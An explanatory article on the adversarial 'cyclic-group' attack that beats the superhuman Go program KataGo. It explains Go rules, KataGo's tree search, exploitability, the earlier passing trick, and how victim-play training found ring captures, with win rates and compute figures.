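# The cyclic-group exploit in Go programs, and why experts did not foresee it

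## Go, KataGo and what it means to exploit a strong player

The cyclic-group exploit is a way to beat the strongest Go programs. The attacker leads the program into building a group of stones that closes into a ring, then captures the ring. Wang, Gleave and colleagues described it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), after training a small program to beat KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, which plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers could tell, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Explaining why that was surprising takes a little Go, a rough account of how KataGo picks its moves, and a few ideas from game theory.

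### The rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move, but they can be captured and removed from the board. The several rule sets differ mostly in how a game ends and how the players score it. Research on the exploit uses a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which Tromp and Taylor published in *The game of Go* (2014). These rules consist of ten short clauses and contain only what a computer needs to run a game.

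Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines, not diagonally, form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in a corner. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, they capture it and remove all its stones from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. After placing a stone, a player first removes enemy stones without liberties, and only then any of their own that still have none. A player may therefore put a stone on a point with no liberties if it captures something.

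This order of removal makes some groups permanently safe. Suppose a black group surrounds one empty point and White has filled every liberty outside. White can play on the inner point, because the stone takes Black's last liberty and captures the group. If Black instead surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, White would have to fill both. The British Go Association's *How to Play* explains that filling either one first would be self-capture, so White can never capture the group. Players call a group with two eyes "alive". They call a group "dead" if it can neither make two eyes nor escape, even while its stones are still on the board. KataGo's rules page also defines a stricter status, "pass-alive", for a group that the opponent could not capture even if its owner passed on every turn.

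If Black captures a single white stone and White retakes at once, the board can return to its earlier state, and the captures could repeat forever. The ko rule forbids such an immediate recapture. White must first play elsewhere, usually with a threat that Black must answer, and may then retake. The Tromp-Taylor rules use a broader ban, positional superko, under which no move may recreate any earlier arrangement of stones in the game.

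The game ends when both players pass in a row. Under area scoring, each player gets one point for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty point from which paths of empty points lead only to their own stones. White also gets a fixed number of points, called komi, as compensation for moving second. Wang and colleagues set komi at 6.5 points.

Under these rules, the board is scored as it stands. If a white stone sits in a large black territory, the empty points around it connect to both colours and count for neither player, even if the stone is dead. Human players avoid this by agreeing which stones are dead and removing them before they count. The version of the rules that Wang and colleagues used removes stones automatically, but only those that lie within an opponent's pass-alive group.

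### A ring of stones

A cyclic group is a connected group of stones that closes on itself. For example, suppose White has a stone on each of the sixteen points along the edge of a five-by-five square near the middle of the board. Black has stones on seven of the nine points inside this ring, and two opposite corners, say the top left and the bottom right, are empty. Black also has stones on nineteen of the twenty points that touch the ring from outside, and we assume White cannot capture these outside stones.

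White's ring now has three liberties, one outside and two at the inner corners. The seven black stones in the middle have only the two inner corners as liberties. Neither group has two eyes, so whoever moves first captures the other. If White moves first, White fills one inner corner, Black fills the outside point, and White fills the other corner, capturing the seven black stones. If Black moves first, Black fills the outside point, White fills one inner corner, and Black fills the other, taking the ring's last liberty and capturing seventeen white stones.

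The rules treat a ring like any other group. It has liberties inside and outside, and whether it survives depends on a capturing race with the stones it encloses. The rings in the games against KataGo are usually larger and more irregular than this one, but the race works the same way.

### How KataGo chooses a move

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced KataGo as a cheaper relative of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. KataGo's neural network takes in the position, the recent moves and the rules in force. It has two outputs that matter for play. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move. The value output is an estimate of the chance of winning. (Others, such as a forecast of who will own each point at the end, serve only to speed up training.)

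KataGo could play straight from the policy output, and researchers call this playing without search. Normally it first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts at the current position and walks down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in it. The network evaluates that position, and the result feeds into the averages of all the positions above it. At each fork on the way down, the search takes the move with the highest total of

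average value + α × policy probability × √N / (1 + n),

where N is the number of positions already explored below the fork, n is the number explored below that particular move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly and that the search has neglected.

As an invented example, let α be 1 and N be 100. Move A has policy probability 0.60, average value 0.55 and 80 explored positions below it, for a total of about 0.62. Move B has probability 0.30, value 0.50 and 20 explored positions, for a total of about 0.64, so the search tries B next. A third move, with probability 0.001, gets a bonus of only 0.01. The bonus grows with the square root of N, so it reaches 0.1 only after 10,000 steps. Search can correct a bad policy, but it is slow to explore moves to which the policy gives very low probability,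 and the values it averages come from the same network.

At the opponent's turns, the search applies the same formula with the signs reversed, still using the network's own policy and values. In effect, KataGo plans against an opponent who evaluates positions as it does. When the search ends, the more positions it has explored below a move, the more likely KataGo is to play that move. Users usually adjust KataGo's strength by changing the number of search steps per move, called visits.

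KataGo trains by playing games against itself using search. The policy output learns to imitate the search's choices, and the value output learns to predict who won. A better network improves the search, which in turn gives the network better examples to learn from. Wu reported that KataGo overtook the final version of ELF OpenGo, an earlier superhuman program, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips. Training continued for years after that. Wang and colleagues estimated that the 2022 network they attacked took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days to train, where one GPU-day is a day's work by one Nvidia V100 chip. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher estimate of 21,681 for the same network. Volunteers still contribute computing time, and by late 2026 KataGo's training site listed more than 106 million training games in the public run.

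### How strong it is

Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which a gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should win about ten games for every one lost. Wang and colleagues estimated the 2022 network's rating on the human scale through a chain of comparisons, starting with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30 at 80,000 visits. They assumed that ELF would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which puts it 400 points above the leading rating of 3,845. They added 150 points for ELF's improved final version, giving 4,395, and the original KataGo was about as strong as that version. The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the original KataGo at 1,600 visits, a gap of about 823 points, and going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds another 834. Subtracting both gaps from 4,395 gives the 2022 network without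 search a rating of 2,738.

| Network and setting | Estimated Elo | Human comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no search | 2,738 | weak professional, near a top-100 European player | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 network, 8 visits | 3,063 | within the world's top 500 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 network, 512 visits | 4,500 | over 600 points above the top human | Wang and colleagues |
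| December 2023 network, 64 visits | 3,951 | above the highest human rating on record, 3,877 | Tseng and colleagues |

KataGo's 2022 network is superhuman beyond 128 visits, and its 2023 and 2024 networks are superhuman by 64 visits. An attack that works only against KataGo without search has therefore beaten a good human-level player, while one that works at 4,096 visits has beaten a program that no person can match in normal play.

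The exact figures are less reliable than the ordering. They rest on long extrapolations and on the assumption that strength is transitive, meaning that if program A beats B and B beats C, then A will also beat C. According to KataGo's site, its ratings may be mildly inflated because its networks only play each other, and it varies the networks in its rating games "to avoid rock-paper-scissors".

In a rare test against a top human in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, as the Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 estimated in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that the handicap was worth about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. In the second game, Shin chose an opening sequence that settled much of the board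 early, then protected his lead. The match fits the claim that KataGo is superhuman, because the best human needed a large head start and still lost once, but KataGo may be less far ahead under those conditions than the Elo figures suggest.

### Exploitability

A strong player can still have a weakness that the right opponent can use to win. Game theorists measure this as exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains against a player than it would if both sides played perfectly.

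Exploitability is easy to calculate in rock-paper-scissors. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, perfect play means choosing each option a third of the time at random, which earns 0 on average against anyone. Suppose a player instead chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games, ties 30% and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.10 points a game. Always playing rock would earn 0, and always playing scissors would lose 0.10. No mixture of the three can do better than always playing paper, so the player's exploitability is 0.10 points a game.

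Constant paper beats the 40/30/30 player on average, but it is a very poor strategy overall because constant scissors beats it every time. Constant scissors, in turn, loses on average to the 40/30/30 player. This kind of loop is called non-transitivity, and it is why beating a player does not show that the winner is better in general.

The same example shows the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. If the 40/30/30 player joins a club where 60% of the members always play scissors, 30% always play rock and 10% always play paper, it will earn 0.05 points a game on average and climb the club's rankings. Its exploitability will still be 0.10. Average results depend on which opponents the player meets, so if hardly any of them play paper, the average gives very little information about how the player would do against paper.

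Go has some 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can compute the best reply to KataGo. An actual attacker's results still give a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability, which is the average score the best reply would earn. Researchers call the attacker the adversary and its target the victim. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the two sides take each colour equally often, perfect play by both averages zero. An adversary that wins 97 games in 100 averages 0.94, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. A sufficiently stronger Go program would also win that often, and Wang and colleagues did not want to count greater strength alone as an attack. They therefore looked for a loop in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary.

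### Why self-play looked like protection

There were good reasons to think that a program like KataGo would have no easily exploited weaknesses left. In self-play, the program's opponent is a copy of itself that can exploit any mistake, so a weakness that is easy to find should lose games during training and disappear. Theory supports this for idealised versions of self-play. In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly finds the best reply to the whole record of the other's past play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy in such a game has zero exploitability.

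As a shortcut, practical self-play trains the learner mostly against its latest version. This can fail in games where strategies beat each other in a cycle. A rock-paper-scissors learner that starts with rock will learn paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the learner doesn't improve overall.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued that games people enjoy, including Go, mostly avoid loops at high levels of skill. In a loop, each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. They pictured a game's strategies as a spinning top, with height representing general strength and width representing the number of loops among strategies of that strength. The top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, where mediocre players have many styles that counter one another. Among the strongest players,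 the better one wins.

The researchers tested the idea on nine games. For most of these, they sampled roughly 1,000 standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. For the video game StarCraft II, they used players from AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learns by training. They used the results to find the lowest-risk mixture of players at the top (a Nash equilibrium among the available players), set those players aside as the first cluster, and repeated the process on the rest. A large cluster indicates many loops. Clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards both ends, and *JiangJun* (2023) later found the same pattern in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. On this view, self-play might cycle early in training, but a program as strong as KataGo should long since have passed the middling strengths where loops are most common.

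Tseng and colleagues list more practical reasons why Go also looked like a favorable setting for robustness. The programs' average play is already far beyond human level. An attacker can only make legal moves. And because Go is already a contest, a program gives up nothing in principle by becoming harder to beat.

But the argument has gaps, several of which are visible in the spinning-top paper. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the middle is wide, but the narrow upper end, on which the case for KataGo depends, is a hypothesis based on experiments. In their proof for Go, the two players use their opening moves as a code, each on one half of the board, to announce which strategy they are following. Each then looks up in a table who is supposed to win, and the loser plays to lose. Half a board has room for about 1,000 bits of this code, which yields a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies.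 Nobody would play like that, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that these strategies are weak.

Those experiments were very unlikely to find this kind of exploit. The Go players in the sample were standard search programs, and none had trained to beat a particular opponent. The Go results the paper discusses come from a 3×3 board, which has no room for a ring with enemy stones both inside and outside it. The paper's proven ordering also applies only to whole clusters, where the higher cluster, playing its best mixture, does at least as well as the lower one. KataGo with fixed weights is a single player, and a single member of a higher cluster may still lose to a single member of a lower one.

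Their guarantee of steady progress also requires a training population that covers an entire cluster, with every relevant style represented, which self-play does not provide. With small populations, training went in circles in every game they tried. Czarnecki and colleagues expected strong starting points, such as a built-in search, to reduce the number of opponents needed, but they had no practical way to calculate how many a game as large as Go would require. They also cited problems that had already occurred elsewhere, including exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

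The convergence proofs assume players who always find the best reply, whereas a neural network learns from the positions that come up and has to generalise to the rest. If both copies misjudge some kind of position in the same way, the copy that could exploit the mistake does not recognise the chance, and few games will reveal the error. More self-play may then improve the rest of the network's play without correcting that misjudgement.

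Wang and colleagues picked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so success would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo with the sole aim of beating it.

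## The first attack: tricking KataGo into passing

The method came from simulated robotics. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had learned through self-play to compete at sumo wrestling, penalty shootouts and similar games. Most earlier attacks on systems of this kind altered the victim's input directly, such as by adding faint noise to an image. Real attackers can rarely do that. A pedestrian, for example, can't edit the pixels in a self-driving car's camera but can decide where to stand. Gleave and colleagues therefore let the attacker control only the opposing robot. They used the term "adversarial policy" for a strategy that wins by provoking mistakes through ordinary moves.

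In one of the games, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of its games against the runner, while the trained adversary, playing as the blocker, won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner, whose input includes the positions of its opponent's joints, moved badly in response. To check that this input was causing the runner to move badly, the researchers replaced it with a fixed, typical position. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary, although it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. Unusual behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of their games against it.

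The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number their victims had needed. Training a victim further against one adversary protected it from that adversary, but when the researchers ran the attack again, they found a new adversary that succeeded, this time by physically interfering with the victim.

These robots were well below human ability, so the weakness might have been due to mediocre play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, tried a related method on board games and poker. If one player's strategy never changes, a two-player game becomes a one-player problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the best reply. Their attacker also searched ahead, using the opponent's actual policy to predict its moves. In two small games where they could calculate the exact exploitability, the learned attacker reached between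 86% and almost 100% of it. They then trained attackers against their own copy of AlphaZero in chess and Go, and those attackers learned to exploit it too.

Timbers and colleagues also noted that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, although the first is clearly better. The amount of training an attacker needs therefore also matters when judging the KataGo attacks, because exploitability alone does not measure it.

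The strength of their Go victim is uncertain because nobody had tested it against KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues later estimated it through three chains of indirect comparisons, with results ranging from roughly the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman. KataGo was a better target because anyone could download it and its strength was much better known.

A position built by hand by Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, also gave a more direct hint that KataGo had blind spots. In it, Black could capture a large white group by keeping several columns of stones connected. Whenever White threatened to cut two columns apart, Black only had to join them. A human can easily follow that rule, but when KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 48% of the games. The position would almost never come up in real play, and the team wanted to know whether an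 opponent could steer KataGo into losing from an empty board. They released their first answer, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, in November 2022.

### Training against a frozen opponent

The attacker plays one side of an ordinary game of Go and can only place stones or pass. It also has what Wang and colleagues call gray-box access, meaning that it can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read the network's weights. Anyone who owns a copy of a commercial Go program has about this much access. KataGo's weights are public, so a real attacker would have more access than the researchers gave theirs. The victim's network stays fixed throughout, as it would in a finished product that users do not retrain.

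They measured success by win rate and by training time, so that a KataGo trained for longer would not count as an attack.

The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the victim's, and each evaluation took about a fiftieth as much computation. The researchers started it from random weights because copying KataGo's would have broken the access rule. They also hoped that a fresh start would lead it to KataGo's weaknesses rather than to a slightly better version of KataGo's style.

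The researchers trained the adversary the way KataGo was trained, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim, instead of itself. It learned only from positions where it was its own turn, because the aim was to beat the victim, not to imitate it. The researchers called this method victim-play.

Victim-play also requires a different tree search, because with KataGo's normal search the adversary would plan against an opponent like itself. In the main variant, A-MCTS-S (the last S stands for "sample"), the search chooses the adversary's moves by the usual formula. At the victim's turns, it runs the victim's network and picks a move at random, weighted by the network's policy output.

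Suppose the adversary is evaluating a move that has a good refutation, but KataGo's policy gives the refutation a probability of only 0.1 and gives a losing pass 0.9. An ordinary search with enough steps finds the refutation, treats it as KataGo's reply, and rates the adversary's move as nearly worthless. The sampling search follows the losing pass about nine times in ten, so it rates the same move at about 0.9. It can therefore find moves that are bad in general but good against this particular opponent, and the adversary's network then learns to propose them.

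The sampling variant models a searching victim inaccurately, because it predicts the moves the victim would make without searching. A second variant, A-MCTS-R ("recursive"), corrects this by running the victim's own search at every victim turn in the adversary's tree. This multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's number of visits, so a victim with 100 visits requires about a hundred times as much computation. The researchers trained with the sampling variant and used the recursive one mainly to find out how much a correct model of the victim would help.

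### Learning while losing

An adversary that starts with random weights should lose nearly every game against a strong Go program, and it can learn very little from a long run of losses about which moves were better than others. KataGo's code already included part of the remedy, a side task of predicting who will own each point at the end of the game. A lost game provides only one result to learn from, but it also provides the final ownership of up to 361 points, so the adversary can learn how stones and territory work long before it wins regularly.

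The rest of the remedy was a curriculum, in which the adversary moved to the next opponent whenever its win rate passed 50%. The opponents were checkpoints, the saved networks that KataGo's developers publish from throughout its training. The adversary began against checkpoint 127, an earlier and smaller network, then played checkpoints 200, 300, 400 and 469 before reaching 505, the strongest network with a reliable rating at the time. None of these opponents used search.

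Checkpoint 127 was an easier opponent to start with than its general strength suggests. Without search, it lost every test game to a simple program that played random legal moves and passed whenever passing would win. Even an untrained adversary with 600 visits of search can find passes that would end the game in its favour, so it probably had some wins to learn from quite early. A curriculum on the same principle could continue past the strongest checkpoint by giving the victim more and more visits, as the team did in its second attempt.

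### The trick

The finished adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the 2022 network playing without search. Wang and colleagues estimate that training it took 20.4 V100 GPU-days, 0.13% of their lower estimate for KataGo's training. It trained on about 92,000 games, compared with more than 56 million for KataGo.

The adversary takes a small territory in one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scatters a few stones inside KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily capture most of them. KataGo is so far ahead by any normal judgement that it passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, but the empty points in KataGo's much larger area count for neither player because the adversary's stones are still there.

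In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the other three, in which it kept playing. After its last move, its value output always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning, and it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. It was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's small network estimated its own chances in these games at 98.6%, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%. A neural network can therefore learn to judge these positions correctly. Wang and colleagues suspected that KataGo had not learned to do so because the positions were so different from those in its training games.

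The adversary was still a weak Go player. One of the researchers, a beginner ranked below 20 kyu, played it twice and won overwhelmingly both times. The same researcher also tried to copy its style by hand against KataGo. This failed under the study's settings, but it worked against a KataGo-based bot on the Go server KGS. That bot was ranked 8 dan, a very high amateur grade, and had an option switched on that makes KataGo more likely to pass. The adversary was also specialised. As it improved against the newest network, its win rate against the weaker checkpoint 127 fell to about 22%.

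A small amount of search defeats the trick. When KataGo considers passing, the search can try a pass in reply, which ends the game. The search then averages in the real score instead of the network's mistaken estimate. At 8 visits, the sampling adversary's win rate dropped to 15.3%. The recursive version still won 87.8% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and by 32 visits KataGo was safe from this attack.

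The first reports gave higher win rates. In one workshop abstract, Wang and colleagues claimed that the attack won more than 80% of games against KataGo with nearly superhuman search, while another abstract said more than 50%. The November paper gave 54% at 64 visits. David Wu, KataGo's creator, then tried to reproduce the result. According to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, Wu found the weakness in the bare network but could not get KataGo to make the losing pass when it used even a tiny amount of search. Participants suspected a bug in the code that runs KataGo's matches, or a change made by the researchers. The figures in the final 2023 paper are much closer to Wu's, and they mean that the passing attack never beat KataGo at superhuman strength.

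### Did KataGo really lose?

Many Go players did not accept that KataGo had lost. In a game between people, any competent player would have called the adversary's scattered stones dead and given KataGo a huge win. If the players had disagreed, they would have played on. In a Reddit thread started by xutw21, one commenter argued that the pass was correct and that the researchers had scored the game by a method KataGo was not designed for.

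Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player who later joined the research team, raised a narrower doubt in the same thread. KataGo had a setting for Tromp-Taylor rules, but it might have trained entirely on a version of them that did not require capturing dead stones before passing. Adam Gleave answered that the team had not changed the scoring rules in KataGo's code.

The details of the rules support the researchers. KataGo trains under many rule sets, and the study used the one most common in its training. Those rules remove dead stones only inside pass-alive groups, and KataGo passed long before its groups were pass-alive. Tony Wang, one of the lead researchers, pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that KataGo would not have won the published sample games under any area-scoring rules it had ever supported. One commenter who had blamed a mismatch between training and test rules checked the definitions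 and withdrew the claim.

When KataGo searched with more visits, it stopped passing and captured the stones. This is perhaps the best evidence that it was not playing by human conventions, under which passing would have remained a good move however deeply it searched.

Another participant in the discussion raised a better objection, which held up. They agreed that the adversary had exploited a limitation in the bare network but doubted that this was a fault in KataGo, because the network exists to suggest moves to the search, which catches this mistake almost immediately. They added that such positions are rare, and that learning to handle them without search would use capacity that could serve ordinary play, or make KataGo annoyingly slow to pass against people. This seems right as a judgement of the program people use, but it does not explain why a network trained on millions of games under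 these rules misjudged the score by more than 200 points.

Some researchers in multi-agent systems complained instead that textbooks already taught that plain self-play can produce exploitable strategies. The team replied that most machine-learning experts they had consulted beforehand expected the attack to fail.

### Taking the pass away

Wang and colleagues dealt with the scoring dispute by restricting when KataGo could pass. They added a few lines of code that set the probability of passing to zero after KataGo's search finished, unless it had no legal moves left or its only legal moves lay inside its own completely secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,600 test games against this version, so KataGo's premature passes had caused the adversary's earlier wins.

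The rule makes KataGo unpleasant to play against, because it plays on long after the result is clear. The rule also created a small weakness in seki, a standoff in which two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones. In one such position, ordinary KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the modified version had to move, played into the standoff and lost by 25.5. The team found this weakness when it trained an adversary that started from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights. That adversary repeatedly set up seki and beat the modified KataGo, but it lost to the ordinary version, which could pass.

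The rule's main purpose was to restart the search for weaknesses. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website about the attacks, explains that without the rule the adversaries would have kept using the passing trick. Training does not push an adversary that already wins nearly every game to find another attack.

So the researchers ran victim-play again with the rule in place, and the new adversary learned to capture rings. It too started from random weights, but its curriculum began much earlier, at checkpoint 39, a network no bigger than its own. It worked through ten more checkpoints to the 2022 network playing without search. The victim then received 2 visits, doubling at each stage up to 131,072. From the 2-visit stage onwards, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving up.

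## The cyclic attack: how it was found and how it wins

The second adversary needed about 200 million training steps to win more than 95% of its games against the 2022 network without search, and another 300 million to beat the same network reliably at 4,096 visits. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), a summary for general readers, gives these figures. After the patch blocked the passing trick, the team began to doubt that the method could beat KataGo at all. Adam Gleave recalled in the LessWrong discussion of the summary that they considered cancelling the run but let it continue because they had some idle graphics chips. A few days later, the win rate suddenly rose.

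### From stray captures to rings

To find out what the adversary was learning, the team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, reviewed games from about ten points in its training, ending with the final version at 545 million steps. At each point, Pelrine looked at five random games against each of four victims: checkpoint 39, checkpoint 127, the 2022 network without search, and the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. All four had the patch against early passing. Five games per victim is a small sample, so the dates that follow are approximate. Wang and colleagues report that every win Pelrine looked at came from an important capture that the victim had misjudged, and that the victim never lost just by playing too cautiously.

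The adversary did well against checkpoint 39 early in training but improved only slowly against the others. Pelrine could not find a consistent plan in these wins. The victims usually lost their stones within a move or two of their last chance to save them, which suggests that KataGo's early networks often misjudge liberties when they play without search. The attacks that worked on checkpoint 39 did not work well against checkpoint 127 or the 2022 network.

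By about 220 million steps, the adversary had developed a pattern of letting its victim build one very large group with few liberties, then surrounding it with kos and single stones in atari. The victim could have captured many of these stones, often saving the group, but it played elsewhere. In many games it then filled one of the group's last two liberties itself to keep two parts connected. This left the whole group in atari, and the adversary captured it on the next move.

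The large group was sometimes a ring but more often not. Tseng and colleagues classify a version from 227 million steps as non-cyclic. It was the first saved version that could beat the 2022 network when the network played without search. This kind of attack almost never worked when the victim searched with 4,096 visits. The victim could usually save its group until just before the capture, and a modest search looks far enough ahead to find the danger.

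Checkpoint 39, the weakest of the four victims, started winning more often at this stage. Pelrine doubted that it judged the positions any better. The attack gives the victim most of the board and leaves many stones in atari, and checkpoint 39 tends to capture such stones even when it is far ahead and other moves would earn more points. Some of those captures happened to save the large group. Human beginners also make many unnecessary defensive moves because they cannot tell when they need to defend. The stronger networks wasted fewer moves this way, which made them easier to trap.

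From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings. It beat checkpoint 127 and the 2022 network without search, but it struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps. Pelrine attributes this to traps that the victim could still escape until shortly before the capture. Successful attacks on the victim with 4,096 visits had at least three moves between the victim's last chance to escape and the capture, and many of the adversary's traps still had fewer. One reason was that it kept surrounding its target with kos and stones in atari, as it had in the earlier attack, although this no longer always helped. Towards the end of training, it set traps that were decided more moves before the capture, and its win rate against the searching victim rose steeply.

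### One game, move by move

In outline, the adversary places a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds the stones KataGo used to do so. *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, includes a game annotated by Pelrine. In that game, the adversary, trained for 498 million steps, plays White with 600 visits per move, and the patched 2022 network plays Black with 1,600.

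White plays poor, unusual moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo, playing Black, estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. Pelrine agrees, in the sense that a human playing Black in a high-level match would also have a large advantage. At move 20, White starts to build a compact group in the top left, which Pelrine calls a "square 4". By normal judgement this group is dead.

Elsewhere White mostly plays on the second and third lines from the edge, and KataGo takes control of the centre. Pelrine suspects this helps the attack later. KataGo is already strong in the centre, so it often ignores White's moves there.

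At move 74, White begins using its "dead" stones to help encircle the black stones around them. More than 100 moves later, Black's group in the top left forms a loop, cut off from Black's other stones, with white stones both inside and outside it.

Move 189 is KataGo's last chance to save the ring. It could do so by playing at a point marked in the analysis, and it would still win by a huge margin. It plays elsewhere. The game continues for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points. Pelrine thought that any human at KataGo's normal level would easily have found a saving move, and that someone who had played for a few months or less might have found one too.

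The defender can save a ring by connecting it to another of their groups, capturing some of the stones outside it, or capturing the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues recommend the last method against later versions of the attack, because the inside stones have few liberties and cannot be defended. An amateur who knows the basic rules of capture could do this almost every time.

An invented example shows how a player can leave this too late. Suppose the attacker needs seven more moves to capture the ring, KataGo needs three to capture the stones inside, and it is KataGo's turn. KataGo can play elsewhere four times and still win the race, because the attacker will then still need three moves and KataGo will move first. If it plays elsewhere a fifth time, the attacker captures the ring on the fifth move after that mistake. If KataGo had needed five moves and the attacker nine, KataGo could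 again have played elsewhere four times, but the capture would have come on the ninth move after the mistake. A player can find the last safe moment in either case by counting, but a program that relies on looking ahead has to look much further in the second case, unless its network already recognises the danger.

The attack also needs a large enough board. The adversary trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19, but it built rings, and won, only on boards of at least 12×12. Tseng and colleagues mapped which points the captured rings covered in many games on the full board, and found almost the same shapes whether KataGo's search used 16 visits or 4,096.

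### Win rates and cost

The final adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below. Wang and colleagues played some of them against the patched network and others against the ordinary one.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of the 2022 network | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no search | patched | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| no search | ordinary | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
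| 4,096 | patched | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | ordinary | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | ordinary | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | ordinary | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The matches against the ordinary network are important because the patch had created a weakness in seki. If the adversary had relied on that weakness, it should have done much worse against the ordinary network, but it did slightly better at 4,096 visits.

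The team played only 50 games at each of the two highest settings, so the true win rates could be about ten percentage points higher or lower. To finish these games in a reasonable time, they also ran many parts of the search in parallel, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker for a given number of visits. Even so, at ten million visits KataGo searched about a hundred times as much as ELF OpenGo had when it beat professionals. A single move at that setting takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

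The adversary tends to win or lose by a large margin. Among ten sample games at 4,096 visits on the website's page *Cyclic attack*, it won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives KataGo most of the board to set up the ring, so it has very little left if the capture fails.

Simple tricks did not work nearly as well. Wang and colleagues wrote four scripted attackers. One played random moves, one played random moves near the edge, one spiralled inwards from the edge, and one mirrored KataGo's last move. The one that played randomly near the edge won 45% of its games as White against the ordinary network without search. Against the patched network, even when it played without search, the mirror attacker won very rarely and the others did no better. The patch had therefore removed the easy wins, and the adversary had learned something more sophisticated.

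Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or about six years on a single chip, compared with 20.4 GPU-days for the passing adversary. It played about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo had played in its own training, but used a larger share of KataGo's training compute because the later opponents searched so much. The version from 227 million steps took only 164 GPU-days to train. After 750 GPU-days, the adversary won 64.6% of games against the patched network at 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 GPU-days it won 94%. The last thousand or so GPU-days added less than two percentage points at that setting, while the curriculum moved on to opponents with up to 131,072 visits.

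Wang and colleagues estimate that the full attack took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, while Tseng and colleagues put it at about 10%. The second figure is lower because Tseng and colleagues have a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo, partly because its later training games used more search. By either estimate, the attack was still expensive for a private individual.

### How sure KataGo is

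In the games it loses, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. Then the estimate collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then it is usually several moves too late to save the stones.

Wang and colleagues also measured this across many games, using a standard penalty for wrong forecasts, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. A player that loses gets a penalty of about 0.7 if it gave itself a 50% chance of winning, and about 4.6 if it gave itself 99%. In the games KataGo lost at 4,096 visits, its average penalty was higher than in ordinary self-play for most of the game and came close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. Since games often continue long after the capture, this is consistent with KataGo's confidence collapsing just before the ring is captured.

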